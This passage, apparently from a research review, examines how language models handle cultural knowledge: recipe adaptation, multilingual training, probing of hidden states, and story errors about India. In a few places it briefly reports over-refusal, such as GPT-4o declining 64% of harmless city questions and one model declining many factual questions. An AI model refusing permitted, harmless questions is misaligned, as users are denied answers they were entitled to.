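For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for five, and asking for probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) similarly found that asking for probabilities did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once. On simple questions, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. If a model can produce varied answers on request, tuning hasn't removed that ability, though the model doesn't use it by default.

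### Less variety and cultural distance

A model could lose variety without showing the failure in premise 3. Variety, in these studies, is how much a model's answers to one request differ. The recipe study measures whether novelty increases from a nearby target country to a distant one. A model could write the same Jamaican couscous every time and the same Spanish one every time, and its novelty could still rise with distance. Gemini's metaphors for death were nearly this repetitive, with a clay pot for India and a falling leaf for China. Repetition could strengthen the correlation between novelty and distance by removing random variation between recipes for the same country.

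Typicality bias probably doesn't explain much of the recipe result either. Raising probabilities to a power makes the most likely answer more likely, but doesn't change which answer that is. Carichon and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so their models always chose the most likely next token. Choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely complete recipe, so tuning could still have changed some recipes, but sharpening the probabilities alone should have had little effect.

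Tuning could matter more in ordinary use, where models usually sample tokens at random. Suppose that before tuning, a model asked for a couscous recipe from any given country writes a generic version with onion, garlic and salt 40% of the time, and the other 60% is split equally among three versions specific to that country. If tuning sharpens these probabilities with the same exponent of 3 as before, the generic version's share rises to 73%. Tuning would therefore make most of the model's recipes the same for Spain and Jamaica, when most had differed. This depends on the most typical answer being generic, which nobody has measured for recipes.

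Researchers could test whether tuning helps by giving the recipe prompts to OLMo 3 after each stage of training. The base model would need a few sample recipes in its prompt, because it hasn't been trained to follow requests. Each version should write several recipes per country at an ordinary temperature and without a repetition penalty. They could then report separately how many recipes are usable, how much recipes for the same country differ, and how closely novelty follows cultural distance. If novelty follows distance in the base model's recipes but not in the tuned versions', tuning is the cause. If there is no such relation even in the base model's usable recipes, the problem arises before tuning, and gentler preference tuning wouldn't fix it.

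## Whether multilingual training helps

To make a model adapt dishes more as people in Rabat do, a developer could train it on more languages, including Arabic, or on more text written by Moroccans in any language. A user could also write the prompt in Arabic. Researchers often treat these three approaches as one, but each can happen without the others. Developers often make Arabic training examples by translating English ones, which adds a language without adding anything Moroccan. A model could learn a lot more about Jamaican cooking without learning a new language, because Jamaicans mostly write in English. In the training data that Sahu and colleagues labelled, extra languages widened the range of places covered but did not increase the share of cultural content.

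In their recipe study, Carichon and colleagues found no systematic difference between the models they class as English-only (Llama 3 and Gemma 2) and the multilingual ones. Every prompt was in English and asked for a recipe in English, so the study tests only the effect of multilingual training, not the effect of prompting in other languages. The researchers acknowledge that using only English may have held the multilingual models back.

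The two groups also differ less than their labels suggest. In the benchmark scores that Rystrøm and colleagues collected, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 80% on a test of Danish idioms, close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 82%. Gemma 2 therefore isn't English-only, and the recipe study compares models with more multilingual training to models with less.

About 5% of the recipes by Gemma 3 and Qwen3 weren't in English, compared with under 1% of Gemma 2's. If the researchers kept the non-English recipes in the analysis, nearly every word in them counted as new, whatever the target country.

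### Speaking a language and matching its speakers' values

Rystrøm and colleagues asked whether models that are better at a language also match the values of its speakers more closely. They compared three sizes of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. All six are now old, so the results may not hold for current models.

The prompts were in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese and never named a country. The model had to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic, such as whether divorce is justifiable, and summarise what each one said. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each imagined citizen as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour on each topic with the real share in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They measured alignment as the rank correlation between the two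 sets of shares, so a model scores high if it puts the topics in roughly the same order of popularity as the country's people do. The highest scores were only around 0.4.

The researchers then fitted a linear mixed-effects regression. In words, it is

alignment = model's baseline + β₁ · consistency + β₂ · language ability + error

Each model has its own baseline, so that repeated measurements of one model aren't treated as measurements of different models. Language ability is the model's average score on three or four benchmarks in that language. β₂ can differ for each combination of language and developer. Consistency is how strongly a model's answers correlate when the same topics are reworded.

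Alignment rose with ability in all four languages for the Gemma models, but clearly rose only in English for OpenAI's models. The table lists the published coefficients alongside each family's range of ability, calculated by averaging the published benchmark scores.

| Language | Gemma ability, lowest to highest | OpenAI ability, lowest to highest | β₂ for OpenAI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
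| English | 37 to 69 | 60 to 88 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Portuguese | 37 to 64 | 72 to 87 | 0.089 | 0.10 |
| Danish | 30 to 66 | 67 to 74 | 0.009 | 0.89 |
| Dutch | 40 to 65 | 60 to 72 | −0.19 | 0.004 |

Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language ability may help only up to a threshold. The Danish scores fit that idea, because OpenAI's weakest model scores about as high as the largest Gemma. But OpenAI's models also differ so little in Danish that any relation would be hard to see, and their one clear positive result is in English, where they differ most. This second explanation doesn't account for Dutch, where the relation is clearly negative, though with three models per family, one unusual model could produce such a result. The larger Gemma models are better at nearly everything, so Gemma's improvement could come from size in general and not from language ability.

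Consistency predicted alignment better than language ability did (β₁ = 0.62). Some of this is arithmetic, because noise in either set of numbers weakens a correlation between them:

r_observed = r_true · √(reliability of the model × reliability of the survey)

An apparent gain in cultural alignment may only mean that a newer model answers more consistently. Suppose a model's underlying ordering of the topics correlates at 0.6 with the Danes', and the survey has no noise. If the model's repeated answers correlate at 0.25, its measured alignment will be about 0.3. If they correlate at 0.64, it will be about 0.48, even though the underlying ordering is no closer to the Danes'. When the researchers resampled the human survey answers, these correlated at 0.66 to 0.84. All the models were less consistent than that, particularly outside English.

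The researchers also checked whether each model was closer to Americans than to the local population. Five of the six models were closer to Americans in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. But the value scores of most pairs of countries in the study correlate at 0.7 to 0.95, so this test relies on fairly small differences.

### Local facts that fluent models don't know

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge in newer models and more distant languages. Native speakers wrote its 1,064 questions in 11 languages, using local sources that included dictionaries, government sites and folklore websites. Each question has one short, verifiable answer. The researchers asked 21 models every question five times in its original language. The scores below combine the share of all questions a model got right with the share it got right among those it tried to answer.

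| Model | All languages | Chinese | French | Korean | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 56.8 | 79.7 | 73.9 | 52.8 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 44.5 | 66.5 | 62.4 | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.0 | 11.3 | 68.9 | 62.8 | 42.0 | 16.9 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro (H) | 44.3 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 34.0 | 27.6 | 30.9 |

Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, nearly matches Gemini in Chinese but is far behind it in Korean and Japanese. Chen and colleagues call this a locality effect, meaning that models know most about the places their training text probably covered best. Scores can be compared only within a language, because the Thai questions were easier than the Japanese ones.

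Claude's very low scores in Chinese and Thai probably don't reflect a lack of knowledge. It declined to answer 39% of all questions, and when it did answer, it was right more often than any other model except Gemini. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 43.9 in Chinese and 51.0 in Thai, and a newer version is unlikely to have lost so much knowledge. Gemini's lead may also be somewhat overstated, because it was the judge and because the researchers used GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, but not Gemini, to flag questions that were too easy.

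These results show that a model can write good Thai without knowing much about Thailand. Multilingual training may still help, since a model trained on no Thai at all would presumably do worse. A small comparison on the 84 French questions gives more direct evidence. CroissantLLM, a French-oriented model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 13.1% (11 correct answers), while the general multilingual Qwen3 of the same size scored 3.6% (3 correct answers). Because these counts are small and the models differ in other ways, Chen and colleagues treat the result only as a sign of a trend. It suggests that French text helps more with French culture than a little text in each of many languages does.

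The missing facts were also hard to find in English. The researchers found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. In a separate test, translating the questions into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5, and giving the model search results in the original language raised it to 25.9.

### How a shared space can erase local answers

Some multilingual training could even make a model less local. Developers want a model that learns a fact in English to know it in Greek too. One way to achieve this is cross-lingual alignment, which brings the model's internal representations of a sentence and its translation closer together. In the version that Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, call MidAlign, part of the training minimises

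L = −log [ exp(cos(h, h′)) / Σ_b exp(cos(h, h_b)) ]

Here h is a sentence's embedding midway through the model, h′ is the embedding of its translation, cos is the cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the sentences in the same training batch. The loss falls when a sentence's embedding is close to that of its own translation and far from those of other sentences.

Having nearly the same representation for a question in different languages is useful if someone asks in Greek what percentage of the body is water, because the answer is the same in every language. But the emergency number is 911 in the United States and 112 in Greece. If a Greek question about the emergency number has nearly the same representation as the English one, the model has less information about which country the user means and may give the American answer.

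Han and colleagues tested four alignment methods on Gemma 3 12B in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They measured shared knowledge with translated academic questions and local knowledge with questions from BLEnD, removing the country's name so that the language was the only clue to it. All four methods raised the average score on shared knowledge and lowered it on local knowledge. MidAlign raised the shared-knowledge score the most, by 2.3 percentage points. A method that trains the model to prefer answers in the language of the question raised that score by 1.9 points but lowered the local-knowledge score by 3.4.

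The losses are modest, since the models got roughly half the BLEnD questions right. Their cause is also uncertain. Three of the methods trained the model on 6,000 English requests and answers that the researchers had translated with Google Translate, and Greek training text that describes American life could teach a model American answers even without alignment. The fourth method skips this training and only shifts the model's internal numbers towards those for English as it runs. It lowered local scores too, so alignment probably causes at least some of the loss.

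Some of the local knowledge remains. Shifting one model's internal numbers in a local direction raised its BLEnD score from 46.9% to 48.1%. But the most strongly aligned models responded less to this shift, and Han and colleagues conclude that some of the loss is permanent.

The recipe prompts name the target country, so a model doesn't have to infer it from the language. Alignment could still matter if it makes the model represent Thai and American cooking more similarly, but nobody has tested that.

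### Writing the prompt in another language

The best-known evidence that the language of a prompt matters comes from *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*). Lu, Song and Zhang gave OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE psychological tests in Chinese and English. Both models gave more weight to the group and to context in Chinese, and more to the individual and to formal logic in English. In a practical example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT recommended an insurance slogan about "your family's future" when asked in Chinese and one about "your future" when asked in English.

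Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, repeated most of these tests with eight newer models and found hardly any effect of language. They used 30 to 60 items in each of their four main experiments, compared with 4 to 12 in the original tasks. However, they had to write their own items because they couldn't get the originals, and they made the models justify each answer. In one experiment, they also told the models, in both languages, to respond as an average Chinese person. Lu's group had found that a similar instruction makes answers to English prompts more Chinese, so the instruction may have removed the difference the experiment was meant to detect.

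A third group, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), tested American and Chinese models in English and Chinese on 18 measures, some of which involved images, in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*. The effect of language matched the known difference between Americans and East Asians on eight measures, contradicted it on seven and was undetectable on three. In one of the contradictions, models mentioned more objects in a scene when asked in English, whereas East Asians usually mention more than Americans do. Prompt language can therefore change a model's answers, but prompting in Chinese doesn't reliably make them more like Chinese people's answers.

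For concrete facts and customs, the language of a prompt is often too weak a hint to get a locally correct answer. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. Across seven models, English prompts that stated the user's country usually beat local-language prompts that left it out by more than 10 percentage points. The largest gap, 68 points, was for Aya in Bengali, although Aya's developers built it to be multilingual. Zahraei and colleagues similarly found that native-language prompts lowered accuracy for Middle Eastern countries.

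When Veselovsky and colleagues asked for short stories, stating where the user lived made the stories slightly more alike, and a model acting as judge rated them more stereotyped. The recipe prompts always name the country, which may be one reason jerk seasoning appears so often in the recipes.

In *MAKIEval*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had seven models write short texts in 13 languages on subjects such as a person from China having dinner. They used Wikidata, a public database, to find out which country each dish, book or garment came from. Texts about a country mentioned 26.5 different items on average when written in that country's own language, compared with 23.6 in other languages. When the prompt named no country, models tended to choose items from places where people speak the language of the prompt.

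Zhao and colleagues conclude that English prompts bring out cultural knowledge best, because naming a country raised the share of items from that country most in English. But the starting shares differed between languages. For Llama 3.1 8B, naming Japan raised the Japanese share from 0 to 22% in English and from 9% to about 22% in Japanese, so both languages ended at about the same share. By the same calculation, Turkish did better than English for Turkey (about 18% against 13%), while English did better than Hindi for India (17% against 13%).

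The strongest case for local languages is that models know more in them than their scores suggest. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models in 13 languages besides English. They estimated each model's ability on a scale that adjusts for how hard the questions are, and then calculated

advantage = (local − English, on local questions) − (local − English, on neutral questions)

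The second bracket measures how much worse the model is at the language in general. For Telugu and Nepali, switching from English to the local language lowered ability by 1.22 on neutral questions but by only 0.27 on local ones, an advantage of 0.95 for local questions. If a model had a 50% chance of answering correctly in English, these drops would reduce it to about 23% on a neutral question and 43% on a local one. The advantage was positive in 98% of the model-language combinations that the researchers display.

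Translation could produce some of this apparent advantage. The neutral questions were translated from English into the local languages, and the local questions were translated into English. If translation makes a question slightly harder for a model, it hurts the local language on the neutral questions and English on the local ones, and both errors increase the apparent advantage. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check the translations of the local questions, but their method still depends on a translated question being exactly as hard as the original.

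In the same study, models from China, the United Arab Emirates and France had a larger advantage in Chinese, Arabic and French respectively than other models did. Translation can't easily explain this, because all the models saw the same translations. Like the comparison of small French models, this result suggests that text from a particular place matters more than the number of languages.

### A multilingual version of the recipe test

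A fair test of multilingual models would need recipes written by people in several languages. Researchers would have to identify each recipe's country from the website or the writer. They couldn't rely on titles, as Carichon and colleagues did for GlobalFusion, because a cook in Rabat has no reason to call a couscous "Moroccan".

The novelty measures would have to change too, because an Arabic recipe and a Thai recipe for the same dish would get nearly the maximum divergence. Researchers could replace each ingredient and cooking technique with a code that is the same in every language, as *MAKIEval* does with Wikidata entries, instead of translating everything into English. With these codes, "cilantro" and "coriander leaf" would count as the same herb.

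Each model would write every adaptation in English and in the target country's language, with and without the country's name in the prompt. It would also write the original Moroccan dish in each language as a baseline, so that awkward wording in Thai, for example, wouldn't count as novelty.

To separate the effect of language from that of cultural content, researchers could train three copies of a small model on equal amounts of extra text about everyday life. One would get Thai translations of American websites, another would get websites that people in Thailand wrote in Thai, and the third would get English translations of those Thai websites. If the copy trained on American content in Thai improved most at adapting dishes for Thailand, the language itself would be helping. If the copy trained on Thai content in English did as well as the one trained on the Thai originals, developers could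 look for better text instead of adding languages.

Jamaica would make a useful control because its people write mostly in English, so training on more languages shouldn't help much there. If a multilingual model improved as much for Jamaica as for Thailand, the cause would probably be something other than the additional languages.

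## Where cultural information is lost inside a model

A model that leaves the lamb and chickpeas out of its Jamaican couscous may lack the information that Moroccan cooks use them, or it may have that information and still leave them out. Better training text would help in the first case but perhaps not in the second. Failures like this have four main explanations, which lead to different predictions.

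| Explanation | Direct questions about the culture | Inside the model | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culture was never in the data | Wrong answers | Nothing to find | More text from that culture |
| The middle layers compress it away | Wrong answers | Readable early, gone by the middle | Training that keeps countries apart internally |
| Tuning blocks it | Refusals, or worse answers than the base model gives | Readable throughout | Different tuning |
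| The model doesn't apply it in open-ended writing | Right answers | Readable throughout | Putting the facts in the prompt |

(Layers are the processing steps, usually several dozen, that every token passes through between input and output.)

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. It could lack facts about small towns, refuse questions about religion and misuse what it knows about weddings. Blocking clearly happens on some survey questions about values, and the small share of cultural content in tuning data might contribute to either refusal or misuse.

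### The logit lens

To test the compression explanation, Carichon and colleagues used the logit lens, a method for turning a model's unfinished calculations into words. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and every layer adds an update to that list:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the state that enters layer l, and Fₗ is the update. After the last layer, the model rescales the state (normalisation) and multiplies it by a grid of numbers, W, with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

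The logit lens takes the state from an earlier layer and goes straight to this last step:

LogitLens(hₗ) = Norm(hₗ) · W

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this as setting all later updates to zero. To use the lens on a recipe, a researcher runs the text through the model, saves every token's state at, say, layer 20, applies the formula and converts the scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if it stopped there.

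### What the recipe study found in five layers

Carichon and colleagues ran the reference recipes, the human recipes and each model's own recipes through that model. They applied the lens to the embedding layer (which maps each token to a fixed list of numbers), the middle layer and the last three layers. They then computed the five novelty scores from the decoded words and compared recipes from a dish's origin country with versions from other countries.

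The gap between home and foreign recipes was small in the embedding and middle layers for three measures: difference, new surprise and divergent surprise. It grew in the last layers for human recipes but stayed much smaller for the models' own recipes. The gap for newness hardly changed across layers, and the gap for uniqueness changed sign without a pattern. The researchers conclude that models lose cultural differences in their middle layers and only partly recover them later.

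The embedding layer is a good check on this conclusion because the model hasn't processed the recipe yet, so every word is still there. If the lens shows little difference at this layer between a recipe with lamb and one with pineapple, it is missing a difference that exists, and it could miss one in the middle layer too.

The late recovery is also evidence that the middle layer doesn't lose the information. Later layers receive only the middle layer's states. They can add general facts stored in the model's parameters, such as that jerk seasoning goes with chicken, but they can't recover which recipe is in the input if the middle layer no longer encodes it. If a difference reappears, the middle layer must have kept it in a form that the lens couldn't detect.

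A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers and the model chooses among three words. The score for "salt" is twice the first number, the score for "jerk" is twice the second, and the score for "paprika" is minus twice the second. None of these scores depends on the third number, which stores the target country (1 for Jamaica and −1 for Spain). A later layer adds twice the third number to the second.

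| | Jamaica, middle layer | Spain, middle layer | Jamaica, last layer | Spain, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 2, 1) | (1, −2, −1) |
| salt | 79% | 79% | 12% | 12% |
| jerk | 11% | 11% | 88% | 0% |
| paprika | 11% | 11% | 0% | 88% |

(The example leaves out normalisation.) In the middle layer, the lens produces the same words for both countries, although the third number distinguishes them. *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly says that early layers may store information in directions that W ignores, which would explain why the lens often produces gibberish there.

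The lens has other problems. Belrose and colleagues found that in two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top word in more than half the layers was often the input token. They proposed the tuned lens, which learns a translation for each layer before applying W. But the tuned lens still shows only what a model would predict next, and early predictions are mostly generic. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied it to four older models. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, compared with about a third at the last. If a lens shows the same few common words for every recipe, the recipes will look alike even when their contents differ.

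A better lens might not change the recipe result much. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens in an experiment on yes/no questions and got similar results, though this was a small exploratory check.

The results from the last layers are easier to interpret but less surprising. In these layers the model is close to predicting the next word, so a small gap for its own recipes may only mean that the text of its home and foreign recipes differs less. The larger gap for human recipes shows that the same model can represent the difference when the text contains it. The analysis also groups all foreign recipes together when comparing them with home recipes, so it can't show whether the model distinguishes a near country from a distant one.

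### Cultural flattening

Carichon and colleagues suggest that compression may flatten cultures towards the most dominant one. Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, looked for this flattening in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model describe its own hidden states rather than reading single words from them, because cultural terms often consist of several tokens.

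The model first answers a question, for example about a popular holiday spot in Greece. The researchers take the hidden state of its answer ("Zakynthos") and insert it into a second prompt, which asks for cultural knowledge about whatever is in that position. They discard items too far in meaning from the original question, pool the rest for each country, and ignore any that appear for every country. The cultural flattening score of country t towards country s is

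F(t → s) = Σ σₜ(k) · 1[k also appears for s]

where σₜ(k) is the weight of item k in country t's list, and the last factor is 1 if the item is also in country s's list and 0 otherwise. Suppose that tagine, mint tea and couscous had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for Morocco, and that only mint tea and couscous appeared for Algeria. Morocco's score towards Algeria would be 0.5.

In Llama 3.1, the lists for countries in the same region tended to overlap in both directions. The lists for Iran, the United States and China stood out for covering much of what the model associated with other countries. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents less documented countries, such as Ethiopia and Algeria, through better documented ones. They may be right, but Moroccans and Algerians do share couscous and mint tea, and the study has no human baseline for how much overlap to expect. A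 longer list will also cover more of other countries' items, even if the model doesn't confuse the countries.

For the least documented countries, the problem may be that models have too little information. Yu and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions in which one wrong answer came from a country in the same region. When the question was about a country whose main language has few digital resources, Llama chose that answer no more often than the other two wrong answers (19% against 21% for each), but it was right less often than on average (37% against 43%). Yu and colleagues suggest that the model has too little information about these countries to confuse them with others, which is what the missing-data explanation predicts.

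The models also had knowledge they weren't using. When the researchers put the decoded items in front of open-ended questions from BLEnD, all three models did better, and Llama's accuracy rose from 48% to 55%. Those items came from the model itself. (The method didn't always help. On a second dataset, where the task was to pick out names from social media posts, Llama's accuracy fell from 71% to 65%.)

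### Activating local knowledge

Veselovsky and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the right colour for Japanese pumpkins once the question mentioned Japan. They also used activation patching on Gemma 2 9B to look for the layers where such a hint takes effect. The model answers a question twice, once with a hint such as "I live in Turkey" and once without. The researchers copy the last token's hidden state at one layer from the run with the hint into the run without it, then let that run finish.

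Copying the state at an early layer had little effect, and copying it at a late layer carried over the finished answer. The researchers could tell because one prompt labelled its options with letters and the other with numbers. Between about layers 23 and 30, the run without the hint often switched to the local option while keeping its own labels. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so information about the country was still present and affecting the answer past the middle of the model.

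They could also get the model to use local knowledge without a hint. They averaged the hidden states for questions with a hint, subtracted the average for questions without one, and added the result, called a steering vector, to the model's state as it answered. The model chose the local city 43% of the time with no help, 80% with the steering vector, and 100% with a written hint. The gain on CulturalBench questions was much smaller, from 75% to 77%, compared with 86% with the hint. A vector made only from questions about people's names also worked on the other tasks, so it wasn't just supplying particular answers.

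This is strong evidence that models contain some knowledge they appear to lack. It explains less about the recipes, because most of those prompts already name the target country. Still, steered stories were more varied than stories written with the country stated, and a model acting as judge rated them less stereotyped. The same might be true of recipes.

### Recognising a name and recalling it

In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) studied 18 newer open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. They listed who fills each of 27 mythological roles, such as the supreme sky god, in ten traditions. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the tradition from a model's hidden states as it processed sentences like "Jupiter embodies the role of the supreme sky god". They also tested whether the models could pick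 the right name from ten options and, separately, whether they could generate it without options.

| Task | Average accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe identifies the tradition | 79% | 10% |
| Model picks the name from ten | 67% | 10% |
| Model produces the name | 26% | near 0% |

The researchers conclude that models represent the culture but fail when they turn it into words. The results do count against compression. The probe worked best at an early layer in some models and at a middle or late layer in others, so models don't seem to routinely erase cultural information in their middle layers.

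But the probe's task was easier than writing, because the sentence it was given already contained the name. The spelling of the name alone was enough to identify the tradition 60% of the time. A model may recognise Ukko as Finnish and still not produce "Ukko" when asked for the Finnish sky god. The probe result therefore doesn't show that the right name was in the hidden state when the model gave a wrong one.

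Chelombitko and colleagues also write that the models replace less common names with those from dominant traditions. This sometimes happened in multiple choice, where about half the wrong answers about Roman figures were their Greek counterparts. It seems to have been rare in free answers. When a model got all five phrasings of a question wrong, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, which looks more like failed recall than consistent substitution of a dominant name such as Zeus.

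Some of the names that a model failed to recall in one language must have been in its training data, though, because it produced them when asked in another, such as Finnish. Asking in both English and the tradition's own language recovered 8 percentage points more names than asking in the better of the two alone, and extra phrasings in English didn't produce the same gain.

### Indian stories and the facts behind their errors

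Apart from the steered stories, none of these experiments has a model write anything longer than a short answer. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) had six models write 540 stories of about 1,000 words, in English and 13 Indian languages, set in particular Indian cities, towns and villages. Each of 108 annotators read five stories set in a place they knew and marked everything that misrepresented it.

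The annotators found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories, and an average of 5.4 per story. In focus groups and surveys before the main study, participants pointed out errors in other model-written stories. In one of these stories, a wedding guest wore a mundavalya, a headpiece that only the bride and groom wear. In another, stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sold chicken, although serving meat there would break religious customs.

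The 88% includes clichés, spelling mistakes and illogical plots as well as mistakes about culture. In the English stories, cultural inaccuracies were the most common type of error but averaged only 0.8 per story. The annotators had instructions to look for errors and no stories by human authors for comparison. A novelist from Delhi might also make a few mistakes in a story set in a village in Manipur.

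The most useful part of the study tests whether the models had the correct information despite the errors in their stories. GPT-4.1 turned the annotated errors into questions, and people who knew the regions checked them, leaving 1,683. For example, one story put a statue of the soldier Paona Brajabashi at a polo ground, so the question was where in Manipur the statue stands. Across all the questions from their own errors, the models averaged 76.9% in English and 59.8% in the Indian languages.

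| Model | English | Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.7% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1% | 61.7% |
| Aya 32B | 72.2% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 71.2% | 63.0% |

The models averaged 76% in English on their own errors. Guessing explains only a small part of that score, even though 43% of the English questions are multiple choice or true/false. If every multiple-choice question had three options, guessing would score about 17% overall, and a model would need to know roughly 70% of the answers to reach 76%.

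A question also draws attention to a detail that a storyteller has to think of unprompted. If asked which of three dishes people in Odisha don't usually serve at weddings, the model has to compare each dish with the occasion. When it describes a wedding feast, it can write down a dish that often appears in texts about Odisha. The model could therefore fail to use knowledge in a story even if no layer has lost it.

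The models still missed about a quarter of the English questions and 40% of those in Indian languages, so a lack of knowledge probably caused many of the errors. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people also contained more cultural and factual errors than stories set in big cities, presumably because there is less text about small places.

A model can make few errors and still represent a place poorly. Llama made the fewest errors per story (3.5) but also mentioned the fewest culturally specific things, such as foods and rituals (46 per story). Gemini made 3.9 errors per story and mentioned 87 such things. Bhagat and colleagues treat generic writing as a separate failure, which annotators will mostly miss if they mark only errors.

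### Which explanation fits which failure

Different failures seem to have different causes. Missing data best explains errors about small towns and little-documented countries, and much of Aya's poor performance in Indian languages. Most of the errors in English stories about India are more consistent with a failure to apply knowledge. Blocking accounts for outright refusals, including some on harmless subjects. For example, GPT-4o declined 64% of Veselovsky's questions about cities when the prompt gave no country. Compression in the middle layers has the weakest support, since its main evidence comes from a lens that misses differences even before the model starts processing the text.

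Missing data is unlikely to be why the recipes lost their Moroccan ingredients. When the better models wrote recipes for a dish's own country, most of the ingredients they listed were already in the human references, so they apparently contain the information about what goes into a couscous. Nobody has tested whether the models fail to use this information, whether tuning makes them less likely to use it, or whether they treated "authentic Jamaican version" as a request to replace everything Moroccan.

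Researchers could separate the explanations with the base and tuned versions of OLMo 3. For each dish and target country, they would

1. ask the model which ingredients the dish needs in its origin country and which are typical of the target country;
2. have it write the adaptation;
3. have it write the adaptation again with its own answers in the prompt;
4. repeat all of this with the base model, using a few sample recipes to show it the format; and
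5. train a probe at every layer to estimate how far the target country is from the origin country, and test it on countries left out of its training.

Wrong answers in the first step would point to missing data. If the answers were right and the second recipe came closer to the human pattern than the first, the model would have failed to apply what it knew. A base model that did better than its tuned versions would point to blocking. A probe that worked in the early layers but failed in the middle ones would be much better evidence of compression than the logit lens can provide. A successful probe wouldn't prove that the model uses the information, so the researchers should also copy hidden states from a Spanish prompt into a Jamaican one and see whether the recipe changes.

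The model might also pass all these checks and still change a dish as much for Spain as for Jamaica. It would then have the facts it needs and be free to use them, but would not have learned to keep more of a dish for a nearby country than for a distant one.

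## What training would have to reward instead

Premise 5 is that training objectives must change. Carichon and colleagues write that current objectives largely overlook cultural diversity, but they infer this from the training recipes of finished models. They didn't train a model on a different objective to see whether it did better.

### What current objectives score

Current training rewards a probable next token, an answer a judge likes, or an answer that passes a check. None of these scores measures what people in Rabat or Kingston already know about couscous.

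A model can still learn a pattern that its training objective doesn't explicitly reward. Suppose the training text contained many human recipes for Spanish and Jamaican couscous. A model that predicted them perfectly, and sampled its own recipes from those predictions, would write recipes with the same spread of novelty as the human ones, so their novelty would follow cultural distance as closely as human novelty does. Premise 5 is therefore too strong if it means that no current objective could produce the human pattern.

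In practice, the objective gives a model little reason to learn the relation with distance. If novelty and distance roughly follow bell curves, knowing the distance saves

−½ · log₂(1 − r²)

bits when predicting a recipe's novelty. For the strongest human correlation, 0.274, that is about 0.06 bits per recipe, while predicting the recipe itself probably takes more than a hundred. A model could ignore distance and lose almost nothing. It would have to pick up the pattern as a by-product of learning what Spanish and Jamaican versions look like.

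Preference tuning could also weaken a pattern the model learned in pretraining, since judges tend to favour typical answers. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) adds that preference data contain conflicting tastes, but that standard procedures select one perspective instead of preserving the variety.

### What model judges count as creative

Preference judgments often come from a model instead of people, so it matters how models judge creativity. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six models, mostly small, inexpensive ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model rated from 1 to 7 how important each of 26 standards is to a product being creative. The standards are ones people use to judge creativity, taken from Loewenstein and Mueller's work on implicit theories.

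On average, the models rated 17 of the 26 standards above the midpoint of 4. They rated standards related to novelty highest, with "paradigm shift" first at 6.77. Of the five standards concerning social context (name brand, mass market, fashionability, social approval and credibility), only credibility scored above the midpoint, at 4.24. However, the researchers say they count a standard only if its whole confidence interval is above the midpoint. By that rule, their published averages leave only 11 standards, excluding credibility.

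They then had the models rate 1,103 ideas that 293 people had come up with for two business problems and for saving water. The models' average ratings correlated at 0.50 with those of three trained human judges. The researchers' reliability figure suggests that a second panel of three similar judges would correlate with the first at about 0.71. The models did clearly worse than that, but 0.71 is a fairer benchmark for them than a perfect 1.

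In a third experiment, people and models rated 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some descriptions included an extra sentence about context, such as the product's brand or how fashionable it was. That sentence raised people's ratings by 0.18 points on average and the models' by 0.01.

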